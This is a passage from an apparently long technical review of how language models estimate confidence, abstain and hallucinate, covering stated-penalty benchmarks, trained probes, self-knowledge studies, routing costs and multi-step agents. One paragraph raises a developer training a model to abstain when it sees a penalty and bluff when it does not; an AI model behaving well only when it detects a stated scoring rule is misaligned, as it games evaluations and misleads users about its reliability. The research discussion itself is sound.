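For Grok and Claude, adding one sentence to the prompt raised the score about as much as the consistency check, which requires a second answer and another call to compare the two. The models also abstained more as the stated cutoff rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they gave single answers, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. Models can therefore adjust their caution when told to, but they are too optimistic about which answers are at least 75% or 90% likely to be correct. A stated penalty sets the cutoff, but the model still needs another source for the confidence estimate it compares with that cutoff.

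### Objections to stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt, so that developers who reduce hallucinations don't drop in leaderboard rankings. In their experiment, the consistency check lowered every model's accuracy when the prompt stated no scoring rule, but when the prompt stated a penalty, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

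The result at zero penalty is weaker than it sounds. Abstaining gains nothing there, so they replaced the check with a different prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The gain was only one or two percentage points, and it came from the second attempt. The experiment shows that a method can adapt to the scoring when the rules are stated. It didn't test training, so it can't show that new benchmarks would produce models that hallucinate less.

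A more basic objection is that people rarely tell a chatbot how harmful a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with no stated rule have the advantage of being closer to ordinary use. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63% to 1.5% when the instructions changed, so good behaviour under one prompt is weak evidence of good behaviour under another. A developer could train a model to abstain when it sees a penalty and to bluff when it doesn't. A test with hidden penalties that reflected each question's subject could check whether a model judges the stakes without being told, but someone would have to decide how harmful each error is. Kalai and colleagues defend arbitrary cutoffs for this reason. Developers can agree on whether a model followed the penalty in the prompt even if they never agree on the right penalty.

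Many real replies also don't fit neatly into the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can still help by answering "sometime in autumn" or by asking which of two people the user means. A biography may contain twenty true statements and one false one. Kalai and colleagues accept that the categories leave out hedges, omissions and differences in the size of errors, but argue that three categories are at least better than two.

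### Questions that have no answer

Abstaining can also be correct for reasons unrelated to a model's knowledge. The Bias Benchmark for QA, which Kalai and colleagues cite as a rare test that rewards "I don't know", includes a question that describes two people of different religions running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The description doesn't say, so a model should be highly confident that the question has no answer, whereas a model that has forgotten a birthday should have low confidence in every date. Both may reply "I don't know", and the reply alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

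Confidence rewards have the same problem. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without the necessary information should say so with 100% confidence or offer a guess with a confidence near 0. Under RLCR, the answer key determines which reply earns more. If the key lists "not enough information" as the right answer, saying so earns 1 and the guess earns about 0. If the key lists a particular name, saying there is not enough information loses a point.

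AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should, including on questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Across the models tested, training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science. This would be expected if the training rewards only correct final answers, because a wrong answer then scores no worse than abstaining.

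Reasoning doesn't necessarily have this effect. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models might use their reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. Yet o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined to answer only 1% to 3% of the same questions, while GPT-5-mini, which also reasons, declined more than half. Such large differences between reasoning models suggest that the rest of their training matters, particularly how it rewarded declining to answer.

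## What does a model learn when it is trained to predict its own accuracy?

A model trained on labels that mark its answers right or wrong might learn to detect gaps in its knowledge, or it might learn how strongly it favours one answer. The strength of that preference is a good guide to accuracy on most questions, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open-weight models in September 2026 to find out which of the two they learn.

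### Ten models, five datasets

The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families. They answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects; MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions; and a set of 120,000 arithmetic problems generated by a program. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had four-option and ten-option versions, which made five datasets in total.

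Yax and colleagues held out whole topics for testing, about a tenth of the questions in each dataset. The test topics were computer science, history and philosophy for MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease for medicine. For arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a single digit, and the models trained on every other combination of operation and difficulty. The models were about as accurate on the test topics as on the training topics, so a difference in difficulty can't explain much of the results.

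The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so one pass through the network gave both a model's accuracy on a question (the probability of the correct option) and its consistency (how strongly the probabilities favoured one option). To train confidence, Yax and colleagues added low-rank adapters and a linear probe on the last layer, and minimised the squared error between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy. The probe gave its estimate after the question and options but before any answer.

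Before training, the models' written confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. But the way of measuring confidence also changed, from written percentages to a probe. The setup also made it unusually hard for the models to do well with written percentages. Even the chat models received plain text, without their usual conversation format or any examples, and had only five tokens to give a number.

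### Why the plots are U-shaped

For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test questions, the plot of trained confidence against accuracy is U-shaped. Confidence is high where accuracy is high, lower in the middle, and high again on many questions where accuracy is close to zero. Confidence plotted against consistency is almost a straight line. Confidence has a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

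An estimator that tracked only consistency would produce this shape. The table shows the consistency of a model on questions with four options:

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other three | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |

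Training on accuracy can still lead to such an estimator. Suppose that the network can detect only consistency, and that when the model puts 0.97 on one option, that option is right 80% of the time. The estimate with the lowest squared error is then the average accuracy on those questions:

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78

The estimate is 0.19 too low when the model is right and 0.77 too high when it makes a confident error. When the model spreads its probability evenly, its accuracy is 0.25. The estimate therefore never falls below 0.25, as long as the model's favourite option is right more often than chance. Yax and colleagues observed the same floor in Qwen3.5-9B, whose trained confidence never went below 25% on the medical questions, although its accuracy on many of them was lower.

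Much of this information was available without training. The two correlations above imply that consistency alone had a correlation with accuracy of at least

0.94 × 0.81 − √((1 − 0.94²)(1 − 0.81²)) = 0.56

so the 0.04 for written percentages greatly understates what an untrained model's output could reveal.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), and this time the plot against consistency was the curved one. When the model strongly favoured one option, its trained confidence was high or low depending on whether that option was right. The estimator had learned to recognise confident errors, at least on these questions.

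### Distance from the training data

Yax and colleagues compared the two patterns by taking the correlation between confidence and accuracy and subtracting the correlation between confidence and consistency. A positive difference means that confidence follows accuracy more closely than consistency. The table gives averages over the ten models and results for a second set of estimators whose probe was halfway through the network.

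| Trained on | Tested on | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | Held-out topics of the same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |

The estimators trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy only on other arithmetic questions, and tracked consistency on other questions. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. Easy multiplication closely resembles the other arithmetic problems, while philosophy is far from the topics that the MMLU-Pro models trained on.

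They checked this on each of the 38,581 test questions. A separate model turned the questions into vectors, so that questions with similar meanings had similar vectors. They defined the distance from a test question to a training set as its average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. For each training set, they measured whether confidence on each test question was closer to accuracy or to consistency. Confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as distance grew, with a correlation of 0.49.

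Distance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation between questions, but the analysis can't show that it causes that variation. Most of the nearby questions that favour accuracy are arithmetic, which differs from medicine in ways other than distance. For example, a few visible features, such as the size of the numbers, may largely determine whether a model gets an arithmetic problem right.

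Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has watched the model and learned which topics it is good at. That comparison does not fully explain the arithmetic result, because the held-out problems all belong to one category. An observer who knew only the success rate for each category would give them all the same confidence, which could not correlate with accuracy. A correlation of 0.99 requires telling individual problems apart. The estimator may have used the size of the numbers, or the adapters may have learned enough multiplication to identify the correct option, which the estimator could compare with the option the original model favoured. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

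### The order of learning and the middle of the network

The correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence first followed consistency on both training and test questions. With further training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. The estimator had in effect memorised how the model did on each training question. On arithmetic, the early phase was very short, and confidence then tracked accuracy on both sets.

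A developer who checks a confidence estimator on the questions used to train it will see it detect confident errors, but the same estimator may miss them on a new topic.

The last layer contains everything needed to compute the output probabilities, so a probe there could easily pick up consistency from the answer that the network is about to give. This does not fully explain the findings, because the probe in the middle of the network still tracked consistency. That probe tracked accuracy less closely, with the average correlation falling from 0.73 to 0.55, and distance from the training data no longer made much difference.

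Yax and colleagues suggest that accuracy tracking needs information found only in the later layers. It might instead just need more computation. They doubled the rank of the adapters to keep the number of trained parameters the same, but an estimate made halfway through the network still uses only half as many layers.

All ten models were small, with weights compressed to four bits each, and none reasoned before answering. The estimators were also given only the question, so they had no proposed answer to check. An estimator that reads "Almaty" can use its own information about Kazakhstan's capital to reject that answer, even if the answering model was confident in it.

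### Can one model predict another's errors?

If a model trained to predict its own accuracy learns about its own knowledge, it should predict its own errors better than it predicts another model's. Kadavath and colleagues argued that a model that can give calibrated answers to "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about what it knows.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether a model was just estimating general difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining data. There were 650 trivia questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. A's average P(IK), its predicted chance of answering correctly, was 0.46 on the questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. B's average was 0.48 on the questions that only B got right and 0.41 on those that only A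 got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions that only it got right, which general difficulty can't explain, but the differences are small.

They then trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own, and only B had an advantage in predicting itself. For B's answers, an estimator built from B had an AUROC of 0.872 and one built from A had 0.846. For A's answers, both had 0.863.

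Kapoor and colleagues found no such advantage. An estimator built from Mistral 7B predicted the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than one built from LLaMA-2 7B. They also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the text of the question and answer. The classifiers did about as well as a probe on the answering model's frozen features. They concluded that what the estimators learn is probably not specific to one model. However, the estimators were given the answer, so Mistral may have done better because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

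Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, dealt with this problem by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, with and without the answers. With the answers visible, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, as expected given that Qwen scored 83.5% on the test and Llama 78.3%. Without the answers, the two predicted about equally well. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time.

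That result is weaker than it looks. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would be right about as often as either estimator. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for finding a small advantage. However, Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and without training.

They also trained one Qwen3-8B estimator on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's own success better than an estimator trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It also worked on models whose answers were not in its training data. On Phi-3-mini, for example, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for an estimator trained on that model's answers. The general estimator was trained on eight times as many graded answers, so these results show that other models' records are useful but do not rule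 out private information. Most of what it learned must concern features that models share, such as which questions are hard and which answers are wrong.

The estimator transferred less well to a new dataset than to new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as an estimator trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the estimator trained on TriviaQA. A correction fitted to 5% of TriviaQA reduced the error to 0.031.

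### Questions on which models differ

Models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions, which makes private information hard to find. If two models agree on 80% of questions, a probe that estimates the second model's chance of success will predict the first model's success fairly well, even if each has information about itself that the other lacks.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used this point to re-examine the question. They trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B would answer correctly. Each probe used activations from either the model itself or another model, taken at the end of the question, before any answer. They tested the probes on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics questions. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics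 questions.

Over all questions, a model's own activations predicted its accuracy little or no better than another model's activations did. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations were better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits a process of retrieving facts from memory. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

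The size of the factual advantage should be treated with caution because, on the selected questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong. Any sign of the other model's own success therefore misleads the outside probe. This effect arises only if activations contain information specific to one model's success, so it affects the size of the advantage more than its existence. Together with the small differences that Kadavath and colleagues found, the result suggests that models have some information about their own factual recall that another model's activations lack.

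### What would count as private information

Another model's activations are only one kind of outside evidence. To show that a model uses information no outside observer has, an estimator built from that model would have to beat the best available observer on the same questions. The observer should know at least as much about the subject as the model does, and should have the model's graded record on similar questions and either its output probabilities or many of its sampled answers.

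The last condition matters because Yax and colleagues found that the network tracks its own consistency. They call this "first-person" metacognition, since the network reads a property of its own state, but anyone who can sample the model's answers repeatedly can also measure its consistency. In Ashuach and colleagues' test, the probes that read other models' activations had no access to the first model's answers, so the 5% advantage may partly or wholly reflect consistency.

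*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states, the network's internal activations, to an error detector that already used information from the output. This raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model, but by less than 0.005 on a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. The detector was already close to its maximum on that task because the identifier itself revealed most errors.

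*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that runs its text through the same layers several times. A probe on the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of a response, before it had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641. A fine-tuned language model given the same text predicted correctness better than that classifier, and the probe did not beat every text-based predictor across questions. The activations still carried some signal when comparing two answers to the same question. The test set contained only 45 wrong answers, so these figures are uncertain.

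A model's activations can provide information beyond its visible output, but the gain is modest and depends on how well the reader used for comparison interprets that output. An intervention would give stronger evidence. If a researcher erased one fact from a model's weights and its confidence on a question about that fact fell at once, before anyone had sampled or graded the altered model, an observer relying on the model's past record could not have predicted the drop.

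### Familiar names and the decision to answer

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes part of a mechanism that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer. When someone asks a question, internal features that lead the model to decline are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. When the researchers artificially switched on these familiar-name features for an invented person, the model made up facts about that person instead of declining.

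Familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether a model knows a particular fact. A model may have read a lot about a scientist without learning the titles of her papers. Recognizing her name can then suppress the refusal, and the model invents a title. Like consistency, familiarity usually correlates with being right, and training can use it without measuring truth directly. The study traced this circuit in one model on a few prompts, so other models may work differently.

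*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined how a model's stated confidence relates to its decision to answer. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. A new prompt then showed the model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The request for confidence did not mention this later choice. If confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict the choice only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

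Stated confidence predicted the choice much better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The gap was about as large for reasoning models as for the others. For the probability of the answer token, the gap was close to zero.

If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a cutoff, even a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, so a gap between the two proves little by itself. Kumaran therefore took models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

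Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a report of how ready the model is to commit to an answer. The data also fit the view that it is a mistaken estimate of correctness, which would influence the later choice in the same way and be just as useless for predicting whether the answer is right. On either reading, stated confidence is a better measure of how firmly the model holds an answer than of how likely that answer is to be right.

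Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same split. A linear probe applied immediately after the model's answer, before the prompt about abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. Kumaran also altered the activations along a direction tied to stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with token probability. Shifting them towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so this direction affects the decision.

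Kumaran's correctness probe was almost at chance, at 0.53, before the model answered, whereas Yax and colleagues succeeded in predicting accuracy from the question. Kumaran's probe read a frozen network and learned from at most 2,000 questions, while Yax and colleagues used adapters that changed the network itself and trained them on between 10,000 and 100,000 questions. Graded training at that scale may build an estimate that the network did not already have in a usable form.

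### Firm false beliefs

Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency is the signal that carries over to new topics because a model has no direct access to the truth. Its training text contains errors, so it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and the two may produce the same internal signal. Consistency is then the best evidence the model has of whether it is right, and some confident errors may be impossible to detect from its internal signals. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they perceive also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

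Some direct evidence supports the claim about internal signals. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Chi and colleagues that when a model recalls something false, its internal states look like those behind correct answers. But they also cite 2025 work by Orgad and colleagues in which a model could encode the right answer internally while writing a wrong one. The two findings may concern different errors. A model that places the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under one prompt and in the Pacific under another has the right answer stored somewhere. If a model instead learned the wrong ocean from its training text, nothing inside it contradicts the error unless the error conflicts with other things it has learned.

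The argument is sound for an isolated false belief. If the internal states behind a true belief and a false one are the same in every respect that correlates with truth, no amount of data will produce a function of those states that separates them. But the activations also represent what the question is about, and false beliefs are concentrated in questions about popular myths, outdated facts and particular kinds of calculation.

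Suppose a model gives 1,000 firm answers, of which 900 are right. Without labels, nothing distinguishes the answers, so the best single confidence for all of them is 0.90. Now suppose 100 of the questions resemble popular myths, and graded examples show that the model gets only 40% of such questions right. A trained estimator can give those answers a confidence of 0.40 and the other 900 a confidence of 0.956, since 860 of them are right. The Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.062. This improvement comes from the graders' knowledge of which answers were wrong, not from any change in the model's beliefs or consistency.

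Labels also best explain why trained probes could separate true answers from popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA when semantic entropy could not. Yax and colleagues found a second case in arithmetic, where the estimator gave low confidence to firm errors that resembled labelled ones.

Labels do not help a model detect a false belief when nothing in the graded data distinguishes it from a correct one. If a model has learned the wrong birthday for an obscure person from a single web page, the question looks like thousands of others that it answers correctly. An estimator may be well calibrated in predicting that the model is right about, say, 70% of such birthdays, but identifying this one as wrong takes evidence about the particular fact, such as a document that gives the right date.

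## Which approach gives better estimates, and can they be combined?

Studies that compare trained and inferred confidence often disagree about which is better, partly because they do not test the methods on equal terms.

In a fair comparison, every method scores the same answers, has the same graded examples and uses the same amount of compute. Majority voting and reinforcement learning change the answers, which affects how many errors there are and how easy they are to spot. A trained estimator has usually learned from thousands of graded examples, so it should be compared with an inferred score calibrated on the same examples, for instance by Platt scaling.

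Finally, the methods should predict the same quantity. Semantic entropy, for instance, scores a question, while P(True) scores one particular answer to it.

### How the prompt changes the result

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much such choices affect the comparison between stated confidence and token probability. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities with the answer placed after each of three different texts.

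| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the question and the opening word "Answer:" | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

On average, stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probability in two of these comparisons and worse in the third, although the answers were identical. The ECE of the token probability hardly changed, even though its average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, making the model look underconfident in the first case and overconfident in the second. Moving from the bare question to the original prompt changed which score had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations and which had the higher AUROC in 8, counting only changes larger than the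 statistical uncertainty.

Most of the improvement in ranking came from telling the models to reply with a short guess. The problem is probably wording again, since a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which leaves little probability for the single word "Astana". When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, which score ranked better never changed.

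The exact answer string also matters. Some researchers compute the token probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer, which lowered the score by 0.458 on average under the original prompt. Stated confidence also varied with the form of the answer. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked only for its probability, the standard form of a correct trivia answer received 0.114 more confidence than an accepted alternative. The correct answer received only 0.056 more than another model's plausible wrong answer, and in 46% of these pairs both received the same confidence.

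These models did not reason before answering, though the effect of the prompt also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. A correction that Kim and Kang fitted under one prompt did not work under another, so anyone who plans to act on a confidence score should measure it under the prompt the finished system will use.

### Scores that ignore the answer

A score can do well on both ECE and AUROC without using the answer at all. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, demonstrate this with a simulation. Each question has a difficulty d, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and every answer to it has a chance 1 − d of being right. The estimator reports 1 − d whatever the answer says. It is perfectly calibrated, and its expected Brier score is

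∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6 ≈ 0.17

Its AUROC also has an exact value. Among right answers, confidence c has the density 2c, and among wrong ones 2(1 − c), so

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2c(2c − c²) dc = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Many of the real methods in the preceding sections have a lower AUROC than this. A system could still use such an estimator to decide which questions to decline, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling it uninformative in practice. But it would give the answers "Astana" and "Almaty" the same confidence.

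They propose three further measures. Robustness is one minus the standard deviation of confidence across prompts that mean the same thing. Stability is the same calculation across different wordings of one answer. Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. They applied these measures to ten methods, including sequence probability, P(True), stated confidence and trained probes, on 11 models. Most methods were robust and stable, but their confidence changed little when the meaning of the answer changed.

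High robustness or stability alone proves little, since a method that always gives the same score would be perfect on both. The finding that most methods are robust to rewording is consistent with Kim and Kang's results, because Xia and colleagues varied prompts that asked for the same thing, while Kim and Kang's largest effect came from changing the kind of reply the prompt asked for. They left out sampling methods because the measures already compare several sampled answers.

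Difficulty can mislead a practical test in the same way. Some systems send each question to a small model first and pass it to a larger one only if the small model seems unsure. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) used a version of semantic entropy to make that decision. On computer-generated arithmetic problems, it worked well, but so did a difficulty measure that needs no model, the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations. On grade-school mathematics, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871 and clearly beat the difficulty measure, so it provided information beyond difficulty there.

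Detecting the small model's errors is also a different task from choosing which questions to pass to the large model. Passing a question on helps only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right. Both are right on easy questions and wrong on the hardest, so the useful cases lie in the middle. A ranking by difficulty predicted these cases with an AUROC of only 0.522 on grade-school mathematics. If the large model correctly answers nearly every question that the small one does, even a perfect signal can save money but hardly improve accuracy over always using the large model.

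### Two benchmark studies

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tests stated confidence, sequence probability and agreement on one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. It also tests CoCoA (Vashurin and colleagues, 2025), a hybrid that multiplies uncertainty from the sequence probability by disagreement among ten samples. The tasks were yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), trivia and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). Each cell in the table gives the ECE followed by the AUROC. The second column shows results for stated confidence weighted by agreement among five answers, and the agreement column uses the average similarity of five answers.

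| Task | Stated, one answer | Stated, five answers | Sequence probability | Agreement | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.183 / 0.646 | 0.146 / 0.646 | 0.203 / 0.673 | – | 0.160 / 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.124 / 0.573 | 0.118 / 0.722 | 0.122 / 0.836 | 0.149 / 0.758 | 0.062 / 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.309 / 0.700 | 0.216 / 0.645 | 0.147 / 0.841 | 0.134 / 0.793 | 0.167 / 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.335 / 0.548 | 0.129 / 0.775 | 0.104 / 0.838 | – | 0.081 / 0.786 |

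On three of the four tasks, the best-calibrated method is not the one that best ranks right answers above wrong ones. On BoolQ, stated confidence over five answers has the lowest ECE, but CoCoA has the highest AUROC. On TriviaQA, agreement is the best calibrated, but sequence probability and CoCoA rank answers better. On GSM8K, CoCoA has the lowest ECE and sequence probability has the highest AUROC. On SQuAD, CoCoA is best on both measures. A single stated confidence ranks answers worst on three tasks. On GSM8K, it averaged 98.8%, while 65.1% of the answers were right.

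The calibration results are less trustworthy than the ranking results. Hobelsberger and colleagues turned sequence probability and CoCoA into scores between 0 and 1 by rescaling them to the range of values in the test set. There is no theoretical reason to treat the resulting numbers as probabilities, and a different set of questions would have given a different ECE. The methods also scored different answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy was about 50% for the answers with stated confidence and 61% for those with sequence probability.

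Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, instead ran 80 models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on a single test, MMLU-Pro. They compared three scores from a single reply: its inverse perplexity, the confidence the model stated as a number, and a separate language model's rating of how uncertain the wording sounded, based on words such as "probably" and "might". The wording rating had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC overall. They left out sampling because it takes more computation and because it measures uncertainty about the question.

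Factors other than hedging may explain part of the rating's success. Tao and colleagues found that very small models often ignored the required format, that the rater tended to call such replies uncertain, and that many of them were wrong. Inverse perplexity was also a weak baseline because the prompt asked for brief reasoning, so the score reflected the wording of that reasoning as well as the choice of answer.

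The same difference helps explain why Tao and colleagues found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base models on all three scores, whereas earlier work found that post-training harms calibration. The earlier work measured the probability of a letter or short answer, or agreement among answers. Tao and colleagues scored whole replies in a fixed format that base models have not been trained to follow.

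More accurate models did not reliably give better confidence estimates. GPT-4.1, for example, was accurate but poorly calibrated. The estimates were better on subjects that require reasoning, such as mathematics, than on those that rely on recall, such as law and history.

### What each approach costs

The approaches place their costs at different points.

| Approach | Cost before use | Cost for each question |
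|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None, or some graded answers to correct the scale | Almost none |
| Untrained stated confidence | None, or some graded answers to correct the scale | A few tokens, or more with reasoning |
| Agreement among K answers | None, or some graded answers to correct the scale | K − 1 more answers, plus the work of comparing them |
| Trained probe or adapter | Thousands of graded answers and a short training run | One short pass |
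| Confidence trained by reinforcement learning | An answer key, many attempts at each question and a long training run | A few tokens |

Training uses less compute than repeated sampling only if the system answers enough questions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that 200 steps of RLCR on an 8-billion-parameter model took 127 GPU-hours. If one answer takes a GPU-second, drawing nine extra answers per question uses as much compute as that training run after about 51,000 questions. Sampling therefore uses less compute for a small project, but a service with millions of users would soon save compute by training. That saving is useful only if the trained confidence remains reliable on the questions those users ask.

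Sampling can even cancel the savings it was meant to produce. Suppose that a router draws k answers from a small model for every question, passes on a share r of the questions, and pays γ times as much for a large model's answer as for a small one's. Pishehvar and colleagues work out that routing costs k + rγ per question, against γ for always using the large model. It therefore saves money only if

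γ > k / (1 − r)

If a router samples the small model ten times per question and passes 30% of questions to the large model, it saves money only when the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer as the small one. If the large model costs only 12 times as much, the router spends an average of 13.6 times the price of one small-model sample on each question, compared with 12 times for sending every question straight to the large model. At that price, the router would save money only if it passed on fewer than one question in six.

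### Tasks with many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by calling tools, searching for documents and acting on the results. Almost all the methods described so far estimate the chance that one answer is right. For an agent, the chance that the whole task will succeed is more useful, and confidence in the individual steps doesn't determine it.

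Suppose a task has ten steps, it succeeds only if all ten are right, and the agent has a calibrated confidence of 95% in each. If errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If errors always occur together, because one misreading spoils every later step, the chance of success is 95%. If no two errors occur in the same run, it is 50%. The confidence in each step is calibrated in all three cases. Real tasks are more complicated, because an agent may recover from a wrong step, and a tool may fail for reasons that can't be predicted from anything inside the model.

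Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent can be calibrated at each step but not over the whole task, and showed how the gap depends on the correlation between errors. They also recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence often predicted success no better than a baseline that used only the current step number. This baseline is the same kind of check as the difficulty rule in routing.

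They also found that averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence late in a task. For example, if an agent says 70% throughout, and 85% of its early estimates but only 55% of its late ones prove right, its pooled accuracy can be 70%, which makes it look perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring ECE separately at several checkpoints. Overconfidence late in a long task is especially harmful because the agent may already have taken irreversible actions.

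### Combining scores after the answer

The simplest combination uses inferred scores that are already available. CoCoA's uncertainty for an answer s is

U(s) = −log p(s | x) × (average disagreement between s and the other samples)

The model that names Astana in 70% of its answers and Almaty in 30% gives each as a bare name half the time. "Astana" has a token probability of 0.35, whose negative log is 1.05, and disagrees with 30% of the samples, so its uncertainty is 1.05 × 0.3 = 0.31. "Almaty" has a probability of 0.15, whose negative log is 1.90, and disagrees with 70%, so its uncertainty is 1.90 × 0.7 = 1.33. Unlike semantic entropy, the hybrid gives the two answers different scores.

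However, a serious drawback of the multiplication is that it can lose any warning the token probability gives about a confident error. If every sample names Almaty, the disagreement is 0, and so is the product, whatever the token probability. Hobelsberger and colleagues mention a more cautious rule, which takes the larger of the two uncertainties. That rule would keep the warning, but would also flag correct answers just because their exact wording is hard to predict.

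Learning a weight for each score from graded examples avoids choosing a rule by hand. It also turns the inferred scores into a kind of trained confidence, whose reliability depends on whether new questions resemble the graded ones.

### Preparing a model for confidence training

The two approaches can also be combined during training. Wang and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning starts from a model whose stated confidence is nearly always high. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of replies gave a confidence below 50%, even when the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model produces, so low confidence is rarely there to be rewarded.

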